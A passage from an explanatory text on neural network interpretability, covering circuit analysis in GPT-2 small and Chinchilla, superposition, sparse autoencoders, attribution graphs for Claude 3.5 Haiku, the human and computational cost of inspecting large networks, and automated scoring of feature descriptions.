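For a note that mentions fever, A is 1, so C is 2 and B is 5. For a note without fever, all three are 0. A researcher runs the network on the fever note but sets A to 0, its value for the other note. C and B then fall to 0 as well, so the total effect of A on B is 5.

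To measure the direct effect, the researcher changes only the value that B receives from A. C still receives the original 1 and stays at 2, so B is 0 + 2 = 2. The direct effect is 3, and the other 2 points pass through C.

The result depends on the choice of the second input. If both notes mentioned fever, A would have the same value in each, so replacing it would change nothing and fever would seem not to matter. Another part of the network may also compensate for the change, which makes an important part look unimportant.

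### How GPT-2 small picks a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022, not the GAM Changer team) described the best-known circuit in a language model in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads in 12 layers, completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple method can find it by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice and outputting the one that remains.

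The team traced the calculation backwards from the output. For comparison, they used sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name appeared twice. They patched each head's direct effect on the output and found three heads near the end of the network that strongly favoured "Mary". On average, these heads gave 59% of their attention to the right name. To check that the heads copy names in general, the team calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

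Wang and colleagues then asked which heads controlled the attention of those three, found four more, and repeated the process. They ended with 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | Connect the second "John" to the first and pass on the first one's position |
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
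| Induction heads | Use that copied information to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Raise the score of "Mary" when the name movers are off |

If the account is right that the model finds the answer by looking for a repeated name, repeating the right name should produce more errors. The team tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the text, and the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the share was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the rise. The team acknowledges that someone could have thought of this test without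 knowing the circuit, but it is still good evidence because the prediction could have turned out false.

### What the 26 heads leave out

On average, the whole model scored the right name 3.56 points above the wrong one, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely. To test the circuit alone, the team replaced the activity of every head outside it with that head's average over the comparison sentences. The difference fell to 3.10, or 87% of the original. They called this measure faithfulness, but it covers only performance on the task. Jacovi and Goldberg's broader definition also requires an explanation to describe how the model reaches its answer.

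When the team switched off all three name movers, the difference in scores fell by only 5%, because eight backup heads took over their function. Some of these backup heads had behaved differently before the intervention. Anyone who judged the name movers by switching them off would have concluded that they hardly mattered.

The team therefore tested whether the circuit and the whole model still matched after both had lost the same set of heads, K:

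incompleteness = |score difference of circuit without K − score difference of model without K|

A complete account should give a small number for every subset K of the 26 heads. There are about 67 million subsets, so the team could try only some of them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small numbers, but a search for the worst subsets reached 3.09, almost as large as the model's full difference of 3.56. The account therefore misses some of what the model can do without those heads. The subsets found by the search mixed heads from several classes in ways the team could not interpret.

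A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's score difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did. Judging the circuits by this measure alone would have favoured the less complete explanation.

The account also leaves out the ordinary units. The model could usually still do the task when the team switched off any one layer of these units except the first, but it failed when they switched off all the later layers together. Wang and colleagues left the role of these units for future work.

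Researchers still use the task as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the right answer is a single token and earlier work had already described the heads involved. These features make new methods easier to check, but repeated success on one kind of sentence in one small model is weak evidence that the methods would work on a clinical language model.

### Answer letters in Chinchilla

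Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the same techniques would work on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, compared with 117 million in GPT-2 small. They gave Chinchilla multiple-choice questions on subjects such as sociology, and it output the letter of the right answer 68% of the time. A version with 7 billion parameters scored 26%, about the same as guessing, so researchers could not have studied this ability in the smaller model.

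Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and one block of ordinary units, called an MLP, for a total of 5,200 parts. Each part adds to the running total, so software could calculate every part's direct effect on the right letter's score at once. On questions from six topics that Chinchilla handles well, 45 parts (32 attention heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the summed positive direct effect. Patching in all 45 from a question with a different answer recovered most of the model's performance on that question.

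The most interesting attention heads, the correct-letter heads, attend to the letter of the right answer and raise its score. Some other heads always favour one letter, some spread their attention over all four, and some seem to amplify a decision from earlier parts of the model. One earlier head carries information from the text of the right answer to the end of the question, where the correct-letter heads use it.

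So far the old techniques had worked on a much larger model. The team then tried to explain how the correct-letter heads recognise the right letter. Each head compares a list of numbers at the end of the question with a list at each answer letter, and attends most to the best match. The researchers could compress both lists to three numbers without harming the heads' performance. They guessed that these numbers represent a position in a list, such as "second item", and tested the guess by changing the questions:

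- Removing the introductory sentence or changing the punctuation between answers made no significant difference.
- With random letters such as O, E, B and P as labels, the compressed heads recovered only a third to half of the loss.
- With the numbers 1 to 4 as labels, Chinchilla itself did poorly, and these heads did not seem to contribute.

The guess was therefore partly right. The heads seem to use both the position of an answer and the particular letters A to D. The team wrote a short program to describe a head, but found that a description simple enough to follow left out details that affect the result. Nobody could use that description to predict how the head would behave with labels such as 1, 2, C and D.

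Finding the parts scaled better than explaining them. Software can rank 5,200 parts as easily as 144, but a person still has to look at what a head attends to, guess what it does and design questions that could prove the guess wrong. Lieberum and colleagues called this manual work "very labor intensive" and wanted future research to automate it. They mostly explained the final steps, and they treated each block of ordinary units as one part, though its many units may do different things.

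### One unit, several meanings

Splitting a block into single units does not solve the problem. InceptionV1 has a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues checked whether these share a visual property, and found that the unit responds to each separately. If two connected units have five meanings each, the weight between them represents 25 possible relationships, and a person reading it cannot tell which matters.

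In one layer of InceptionV1, a unit detects cars by combining wheels at the bottom with windows at the top. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, rather than keeping it in a single unit. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it lets a network store more features than it has units.

A small invented example shows how this can work. Suppose a network has to store three features in two numbers:

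| What the picture shows | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Boat | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a dog, a later layer multiplies the stored numbers by the dog's numbers and adds the results. This gives 1 for a dog and −0.5 for a car or a boat, and the network can treat negative results as zero. The same check works for the other two features. But if a picture shows both a dog and a car, the stored numbers add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and the checks for dog and car each give 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

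A person who looked only at the first number could not tell cars from boats, because its value is the same for both. The features are easy to read only for someone who knows which combinations of numbers to look for.

### Extracting features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for those combinations. It learns to rebuild the original network's activations as a sum:

activations ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

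Each d is a list of numbers that represents one feature, and each a is that feature's strength on the current input. The list of possible features is usually much longer than the list of units, but training penalises the autoencoder for using many of them at once:

loss = reconstruction error + λ × penalty for active features

A higher λ makes fewer features active on each input, so the result is easier to read but less accurate. According to Barez and colleagues, by mid-2024 researchers could extract features this way from models with billions of parameters.

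Cammarata and colleagues had noticed that the ten curve-detecting units left gaps between some angles. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same network and found more curve detectors that filled earlier gaps. Months of studying single units had not revealed these detectors because no single unit represented them.

Features extracted by a sparse autoencoder come without names, so someone has to look at the images or texts that activate each feature and decide what they have in common. In a concept bottleneck model, experts choose a concept such as "bone spur" first and train a unit to match it. Sparse autoencoder features may also be partly a product of the method. The known problems that Barez and colleagues list include that training can produce duplicate features and that a different random starting point can lead to different ones.

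A sparse autoencoder describes a network's activations at one point but does not show how the network calculated them. Transcoders address this by learning to predict the output of a layer of ordinary units from its input, again using only a few active features at a time. Researchers can then put a transcoder in the layer's place and follow how one feature affects another.

### Attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku

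At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. They explained one output token at a time:

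1. A transcoder with 30 million features replaces the model's ordinary units.
2. Software runs the prompt, copies the attention patterns from the original model, and adds correction terms wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original.
3. It calculates how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying the feature's activation by the weight between them. The result is an attribution graph, a map of features with arrows between them.
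4. It removes the least important parts of the map. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and correction terms, and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by 20%.
5. A researcher reads examples of text that activate the remaining features, labels them, and groups similar ones by hand.
6. The team suppresses or strengthens a group in the original model and checks whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

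The fifth step takes much of the human work. A graph can have millions of arrows before the software trims it, and often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows afterwards. To make the simple diagrams in the published work, a person had to decide which features belonged together.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The researchers grouped features for Dallas, Texas, capitals and the output "Austin". The graph showed a two-step path from Dallas to Texas and then, combined with "capital", to Austin. It also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both.

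When the team suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker and the model output other state capitals. When the team replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento". The team had chosen the feature labels and groups before these experiments, so it could not have adjusted them to fit the results. This is strong evidence that the model represents the state as an intermediate step.

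Graphs can also reveal mechanisms that nobody was looking for. The team expected the model to choose a rhyme only at the end of a line. Instead, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the line began, and suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a line ending in "habit". The team saw such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

### Where the replacement differs from the model

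The graph describes a replacement model, which may work differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest transcoder for a smaller, 18-layer model, without correction terms. On tokens that the original model had predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, the replacement made the same prediction 50% of the time. The correction terms make the outputs match exactly on the prompt under study, but nobody can interpret those terms. Matching outputs are also weak evidence of a matching calculation, as Rudin's rearrest example showed. The experiments on the original model are therefore essential.

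Because the graph copies the attention patterns, it also can't show why information moved from one word to another, only what moved. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, the S-inhibition heads perform the crucial step of turning attention away from "John". An attribution graph of that sentence would take the result of this step as given, so it could miss the main reason the model answers "Mary".

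Labels can also be too narrow or too broad for a particular prompt. One of the Texas features in the Dallas example is active on text about law and government in Texas. The legal part of its meaning hardly matters for finding the capital, but it could matter a lot in another prompt. Lindsey and colleagues describe their diagrams as highly simplified and partly subjective.

### The hours behind a graph

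Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A trained person could sometimes see a key mechanism in under ten minutes and usually had the overall picture within one to two hours, before running any experiments to check it. Anthropic estimates that the work takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts with only tens of words. If each attempt takes 1.5 hours and one in four succeeds, a useful explanation takes about 6 hours on average, plus testing.

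Each graph covers a single token. A discharge summary of 300 words might have 400 tokens, and at 1.5 hours per graph, reading all the graphs would take 600 hours. Most of those tokens would be routine, so a reviewer might study only the diagnosis and the drug names, but would then have to know in advance where a problem was likely to be. The patient's record would also be far longer than any prompt in these studies. Anthropic expects to need better methods, and perhaps AI assistance in reading the graphs, before the approach can handle thousands of words.

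The figure of one in four is the researchers' own impression, and "satisfying" has no fixed definition. They also chose the published examples from their successes. Lindsey and colleagues caution that if their method found nothing wrong with a model, this would be only modest evidence that the model was safe, since they could easily have missed a problem. The same caution applies to a hospital that uses the method and finds nothing wrong.

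### Other researchers check the labels

Researchers now use hand-made accounts as a standard for judging automated systems, so the accuracy of those accounts matters more. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) compared the descriptions in six published circuit studies with those of an AI system. Some disagreements came from problems with the human descriptions.

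Earlier researchers studying the indirect-object task in Pythia-160M, another small language model, had labelled one of its heads a previous-token head, meaning that it attends to the word before. The AI system's experiments did not consistently show this pattern, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of general text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. In a second study, on how a model tracks which object is in which box, several heads did not consistently perform the role described in the published account.

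The labels still have some use despite these results. A head may attend to the previous token reliably in one kind of sentence and do something else elsewhere, and 42% could still be well above the rate for an average head. But a short name such as "previous-token head" suggests that the behaviour is constant, and someone who relied on it to predict the model's behaviour on new text would often be wrong. Reporting how often each description holds, and on what kind of text, would help later researchers judge when to rely on it.

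## How human work grows with the size of the network, studied from 2020

Haklay and colleagues could recheck a few attention heads because earlier researchers had singled them out. Nobody has examined every part of a large network this way. Whether people could do so depends on the number of parts, the time each takes, and whether that time changes as networks grow. Larger networks might be easier to read, because having more units reduces the need for superposition, in which features share units. They might also be harder to read, if they detect patterns that people do not notice.

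### Nine networks and 767 units

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this on nine image classifiers with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. The smallest and oldest was GoogLeNet, which Olah and colleagues studied under the name InceptionV1. Some of the others were deeper or wider, and two were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. The team randomly picked about 85 units from each network, 767 in all.

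Online workers saw nine photographs that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it least. They then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and chose the one that would activate the unit more. Guessing would give a score of 50%. Thirty people judged each unit, and each person made 40 choices, plus some for practice and five obvious ones to check attention. The team collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed its quality checks.

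People chose correctly about 80% of the time for all nine networks. No network scored higher than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs scored slightly lower. The team also tried replacing the example photographs with computer-generated images that activate a unit as strongly as possible, like those that had helped Cammarata and colleagues recognise curve detectors. People did worse with these images than with photographs for every network tested.

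A score of 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because both new photographs came from the extremes. For two networks, the team repeated the test with slightly less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of a unit's activity. Scores fell sharply, and with generated images they fell almost to 50%. Units that were easy at the extremes were not reliably easy in the harder test. The curve detector that Cammarata tested was also harder to recognise when only weakly active.

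### Right answers by elimination

People can also choose correctly without knowing what a unit detects. If the low-activity examples are full of corn and one of the new photographs shows corn, a participant can pick the other one.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* by replacing the high-activity examples with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but the transformer's score was further above its baseline.

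Colin and colleagues designed two tests that people could not answer by eliminating a wrong option. In one, people clicked on the part of a new image where they expected a feature to be active. In the other, they described the feature in words. The features came from sparse autoencoders, and 377 participants gave about 13,400 usable answers on six vision transformers.

A network trained only to classify labelled photographs scored 86 on the clicking test, where random guessing would score 50. Four foundation models of similar size, which learn from broader data and can be used for many tasks, scored between 71 and 80. People were most confident in their descriptions of features from DINOv2, the foundation model with the lowest clicking score.

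Colin and colleagues found no significant link between a network's interpretability and its performance on vision tasks, but they studied only six networks, too few to rule one out. Networks did better on both tests when their features were active in small, definite areas of an image. How developers train a network may therefore matter more than its size. The models that Madsen and colleagues trained with named concepts improved on measures of interpretability as computing increased.

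### A score without human judges

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with software that compares images. For each new photograph q, it calculates:

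match(q) = average similarity to the high-activity examples − average similarity to the low-activity examples

It then estimates the chance of choosing correctly:

p = σ(α × (match of the right photograph − match of the wrong one))

The function σ turns any number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50% and 2 becomes 88%. The constant α sets how much a difference in similarity affects that probability, and the team fitted it to a small share of the human scores. The similarity comes from a network trained to match human judgments of which images look alike. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 choices.

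These scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the human scores for whole networks and 0.80 for single units. The human scores were noisy enough that even a perfect measure would have reached only about 0.82 for single units. The team also used the software to predict the 42 easiest and 42 hardest units in each of two networks, among units that nobody had tested. When 236 people took the test, they scored higher on the units predicted to be easy than on random units, and lower on those predicted to be hard. This is strong evidence that the software can stand in for people on this task.

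The team then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, and estimated that doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. Networks that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units, with a correlation of about −0.5. When the team followed one network through training, the average interpretability score peaked after the first pass through the data, then declined as accuracy rose. The researchers suspect that units detect simple things such as colours at first and more complicated patterns later.

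The software's score shares the weaknesses of the task it imitates, since it uses extreme photographs and can benefit from elimination. It also depends on whether a unit's examples look alike, so it would presumably underrate a unit for an abstract property that people can name. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared several other automatic measures for features in vision networks, including how few features are active at once and how similar each feature's images are. The measures did not correlate with one another, so a developer could make a network look more interpretable just by switching measures.

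### The hours for a million units

The 2023 study paid $2.79 a session at a target of $15 an hour, which works out at 12 or 13 seconds per choice. Suppose people tested a network with a million units at 10 seconds per choice:

1,000,000 units × 10 seconds × 30 judges = 300 million seconds, or about 83,000 hours

This is a year's full-time work for about 42 people. At $15 an hour it would cost $1.25 million, which a large AI company could afford once. But retraining can change what each unit responds to, so people would have to repeat the work. Doing this for a new version every quarter would take about 333,000 hours a year. The transcoder that Anthropic's researchers used for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and testing each one once would take 2.5 million hours.

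Using one judge per unit would cut the 83,000 hours to about 2,800 and still be enough to estimate the network's average score. Colin and colleagues found in a pilot that testing more features improved such estimates more than repeating the test on the same features. But one judge could not reliably assess a particular unit, because a single right answer could easily be a guess.

All these hours would produce only a score for how recognisable each unit's strongest examples are. To explain the network's behaviour, people would also have to study how units work together, and the number of combinations grows faster than the number of units. The following table compares two simple networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer:

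| | 10 layers of 1,000 units | 10 layers of 2,000 units | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 10,000 | 20,000 | 2 times |
| Connections between neighbouring layers | 9 million | 36 million | 4 times |
| Paths from the first layer to the last | 10³⁰ | about 10³³ | 1,024 times |

A part of a transformer can directly affect later layers, not just the next one. Lieberum and colleagues studied Chinchilla, whose 5,200 attention heads and blocks form about 13 million pairs. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, concludes that analysing heads one by one becomes infeasible in models with 70 billion parameters or more, partly because of these combinations across layers.

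Most paths have little effect on any given output, so nobody needs to read 10³⁰ of them. Software can discard the unimportant ones, as it does when trimming an attribution graph. But finding the smallest set of parts that explains an output can take too long even for a computer.

### Explanations that are hard to compute

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) examines how much computation different explanations require. It covers models that take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer, such as a diagnosis based on a list of findings.

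Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm can solve it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. For the problems called intractable here, every known algorithm can take exponentially longer as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe no fast algorithm exists. Fifty yes-or-no findings have about 10¹⁵ combinations, which a computer checking a billion per second would get through in 13 days. Sixty findings would take it more than 36 years.

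Barceló and colleagues compared three questions across three kinds of model:

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the findings that would change the answer? | Tractable | Tractable | Intractable |
| What is the smallest set of findings that settles the answer, whatever the others are? | Intractable | Tractable | Intractable, and probably harder than for trees |
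| If some findings are known, how many combinations of the rest give a "yes"? | Tractable | Intractable to count exactly, but tractable to approximate | Intractable, even to approximate |

In a linear model, a program can answer the first question by ranking the findings by how strongly each supports the current answer, then reversing the strongest first. This does not work for a neural network, because the effect of one finding can depend on all the others. Counting combinations is also tractable for a linear model if its weights are small whole numbers. Scorecards like those of Zhu and colleagues meet this condition if their items are yes-or-no questions, which is another reason to use them.

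These proofs hold even for networks with just a few layers, so keeping a network shallow does not make the questions tractable. Barceló and colleagues used a finer analysis to show that, under a further unproven assumption, the first question is harder for deep networks than for shallow ones. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extended this kind of analysis from single decisions to the logic of a whole model.

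These results broadly support the common view that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks, but they measure computing time, not human understanding. A physician can follow one path through a small decision tree and get a valid reason for its answer, even though finding the shortest reason is intractable for trees in general. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one.

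### The smallest circuit

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) applies the same approach to circuits in networks made of ordinary units, which are also a component of transformers. It is intractable to find a circuit of at most a given size that produces the network's output for one input when everything else is switched off. Requiring the circuit to match the network on every possible input makes the problem harder still. It is also intractable to find a small set of units whose removal changes the output, or a small set to replace by activation patching.

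Limiting the number of layers does not remove the difficulty. For several of these problems, Adolfi and colleagues also proved that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size. When a program returns an unnecessarily large circuit, people have extra parts to study.

A circuit can match a network in tests and fail elsewhere, perhaps because testing it on individual inputs does not show that it matches on all of them. For example, a circuit that matches the network on a thousand patients' records is not guaranteed to match it on the next patient's.

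Some useful questions are tractable. A program can quickly find units that are active on one set of images and inactive on another, because it can test each unit separately. It can also find a circuit that reproduces an output and contains at least one unit known to be essential. It can do this by switching off units one after another until the output changes. The last unit switched off is essential to the circuit that remained just before that step, though that circuit may also contain units that do nothing. Adolfi and colleagues think existing circuit-finding programs solve this easier problem well, which would explain why they produce interesting results without reliably finding the smallest circuit.

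A worst-case theorem rules out a fast method that works for every network, but it does not show that a particular network trained on chest X-rays is a hard case. The proofs use networks built to encode problems already known to be hard, and training might never produce anything like them. Adolfi and colleagues showed that some of their circuit problems can be translated into a logic problem that is intractable in the worst case, but software already solves many large practical examples of that problem.

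A limited question can also be easy to answer. If a physician only wants to know whether changing one or two of 50 findings would reverse a diagnosis, a program needs to check just 1,275 possibilities.

Adolfi and colleagues are less optimistic about trained networks. They acknowledge that real networks could have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise because circuit-finding programs give inconsistent results. They still argue that intractability "should not paralyze efforts to interpret neural network models". The theorems are a good reason to doubt any tool that promises to find the smallest circuit in every network, but they hardly justify giving up on explaining one diagnosis.

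### What a random sample misses

People can estimate an average across a network by inspecting a random sample of its units, and the sample does not have to grow with the network. If 80% of the units are recognisable, a sample of 100 will usually give an estimate within about 8 percentage points, whether the network has ten thousand units or a billion. This is why the 2023 study could compare whole networks after testing about 85 units from each.

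Sampling works much less well for finding rare faults. If a share f of the parts is faulty and people examine n random parts, then:

chance of missing every fault = (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose 1 part in 10,000 is faulty. A sample of 100 parts misses every fault with a probability of 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. For a 95% chance of finding at least one fault, people would have to examine about 30,000 parts. If 30 judges each spent 10 seconds on every part, this would take 2,500 hours of work in total, assuming people recognise a fault when they see it. If they recognised only half the faults, they would need to examine twice as many parts.

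A network with a million parts would have 100 such faults. Finding one would reveal a problem but probably leave the other 99 in place. Even one fault can matter, as the asthma term did in the pneumonia model.

Researchers can also inspect only the parts of a network relevant to one task. Colin and colleagues selected the three features that contributed most to the network's prediction for each of 559 photographs. Because many photographs shared features, the selection contained 500 to 1,300 different features per network, out of as many as 7,680. Lieberum and colleagues narrowed down Chinchilla's parts in a similar way.

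This is a good way to investigate why a model gave a particular answer. Its value as a safety check depends on which cases people test. If part of a diagnostic network is active only for patients with a rare implant, and the test cases include no such patient, nobody will look at that part. Importance can also be misleading when parts compensate for one another, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small.

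### Letting software choose what people check

A better approach is to have software examine every part using little compute and send the most suspicious ones to people. Suppose a network has a million parts, 100 of them faulty, and the software flags 10,000 parts that include half of the faults, so 1 in 200 flagged parts is faulty. A random sample of 100 flagged parts has a 39% chance of including a fault, compared with 1% for a sample of 100 from the whole network. To have a 95% chance of finding a fault, people need to examine about 600 flagged parts, compared with about 30,000 parts sampled from the whole network.

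The software score of Zimmermann and colleagues can guide such a search, since it picked out units that people then found hard to understand. The same principle can reduce the work of checking a single unit. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used it to test written descriptions of units, such as "lizard". A description is accurate if the unit is active on images that fit it and inactive on the rest. To test "lizard" fully, workers would have to check every image in a large dataset for lizards, which would cost about $600 per description with three workers per image.

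A small random sample might contain no lizards at all. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used an inexpensive vision model to estimate which images showed the concept, and sampled more heavily where this estimate and the unit's activity suggested that an image would be informative. To keep the selection from biasing the result, they weighted each answer:

weight = chance of selection in a uniform random sample / actual chance of selection

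An image that was ten times as likely to be selected counts for a tenth as much. This method needed about a thirtieth as many labels as uniform sampling to reach similar accuracy.

The workers' mistakes were a separate problem, because they gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time. If a concept appears in 1% of images, most of the "yes" answers will be mistakes. Suppose two of three workers say that an image shows a lizard. A majority vote would accept this, but the probability that they are right is only:

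(0.01 × 0.87² × 0.13) / (0.01 × 0.87² × 0.13 + 0.99 × 0.13² × 0.87) = 6%

If all three say yes, the probability is 75%. Using these probabilities instead of votes cut the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five. Together, the two methods cut the estimated cost of the team's main study from $108,000 to $720. The team had checked the methods with real workers on only five units with clear concepts, so the savings could be smaller for concepts that are harder to recognise.

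A targeted search finds a fault only if the software's signal is related to it. The score of Zimmermann and colleagues identifies units that people cannot recognise, but a recognisable unit can be harmful too. For example, a unit in a skin cancer classifier that responded clearly to a pink tint could score high for interpretability and still contribute to wrong diagnoses. A dermatologist could find it by searching for units that respond to colour, but would first have to suspect colour, and in the pneumonia model nobody had suspected the chest pain term.

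Reviewers therefore have reason to spend some of their hours on parts that the software has not flagged. Oikarinen and colleagues gave every image at least a small chance of selection, and a hospital could do the same with the parts of a network. If reviewers found faults in 5 of 100 randomly chosen unflagged parts, the hospital would know that its search was missing a common problem. Finding none would not rule out faults as rare as 1 in 10,000.

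## Language models explain the parts of other networks, from 2023

Before people can check what a unit does, someone has to propose an answer, and a network with a million units needs a million proposals. In automated interpretability, AI models write, test or score explanations of a network's parts. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the basic method at OpenAI:

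1. GPT-4 sees pieces of text with a unit's activation on each token, and writes a short description of the unit. An example in a news report by InfoQ (2023) is that the unit's main job is to "find phrases related to community".
2. GPT-4 then sees only the description and a text, and predicts the unit's activation on each token.
3. A program compares the predictions with the real activations. Their correlation is the description's score.

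The second step is like forward simulation, but a language model takes the person's place and predicts the activity of one unit instead of the whole model's output.

Here is a small example with invented numbers:

| | Our | neighbours | met | local | volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Prediction from "community" | 0 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Prediction from "verbs" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

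The score is the Pearson correlation, where a is the real activation, p is the prediction, and ā and p̄ are their averages:

score = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

This gives 66 / √(88 × 60) = 0.91 for "community" and −0.48 for "verbs". The score depends on the pattern of the predictions and not their overall size, so multiplying every prediction by ten would not change it.

Bills and colleagues applied the method to all 307,200 units of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. According to OpenAI's summary of the project, just over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Contractors wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. Scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its descriptions. The method worked less well on larger networks.

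Part of the problem is that many units have several unrelated meanings. A description can also be right about when a unit is active but leave out what the unit does. In OpenAI's example, a unit that is active on full stops might prepare the network to write a capital letter, or it might count sentences.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether each unit was active on all the texts that fitted GPT-4's description of it and on no others, and whether changing the unit's activity affected how the network handled the concept described. Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the units had little or no causal effect on the concepts they were supposed to represent.

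### Scoring by detection

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer has to predict a number for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, asked the scorer simpler questions instead. They also described features from sparse autoencoders, which are usually easier to interpret than single units. For each feature, Llama 3.1 70B read 40 short examples and wrote a description. A scorer then used the description to distinguish texts that activate the feature from texts that do not.

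The table compares the methods using the same Llama model as scorer, except in the last row, where a much smaller model does the scoring. The last column gives the rank correlation between each method's scores and people's ratings of 81 descriptions.

| Method | Question | Cost per 100,000 features | Match with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How active is the feature on each token? | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
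| Detection | Does this text activate the feature? | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Do the marked tokens fit the description? | $676 | 0.69 |
| Embedding | How similar are the text and the description? | about $50 | 0.32 |

Detection therefore matched people's ratings about as well as simulation did, for a sixth of the price or less. Fuzzing matched them better than either. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both detection and fuzzing, because a description can identify the right words but the wrong contexts.

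Writing the descriptions cost about $200 per million features. At these prices, describing the 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku would cost $6,000, and scoring the descriptions by detection would cost about $176,000. Human testing would take 2.5 million hours.

The choice of examples affects the descriptions. Descriptions based only on a feature's strongest examples were precise but missed much of its weaker activity, while those based on the whole range were sometimes too vague to be useful. In one large set of features, 15% were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so the language model had nothing to describe. A sample closer to the autoencoder's training text reduced that share to 1%. A hospital would have the same problem with a feature for a rare disease if its sample included no patients with that disease.

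Some features are easier to describe by their effects on the model's output than by the inputs that activate them. One feature in Paulo and colleagues' study made the model write words about reputation, but no simple input pattern explained when it was active. The team therefore also scored descriptions by strengthening a feature and checking whether the model's resulting text fitted the description. Some features with low fuzzing scores did well on this test.

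### High scores without reading the description

A scorer can also do well without using the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing results for 500 GPT-2 small features on Neuronpedia, a public feature database. In 91% of the examples that activated a feature, the token with the strongest activation was exactly in the middle, because the software had cut the text around it. In the examples that did not activate the feature, the software almost never marked the middle token. A scorer could therefore tell most of the examples apart by checking whether the middle token was marked.

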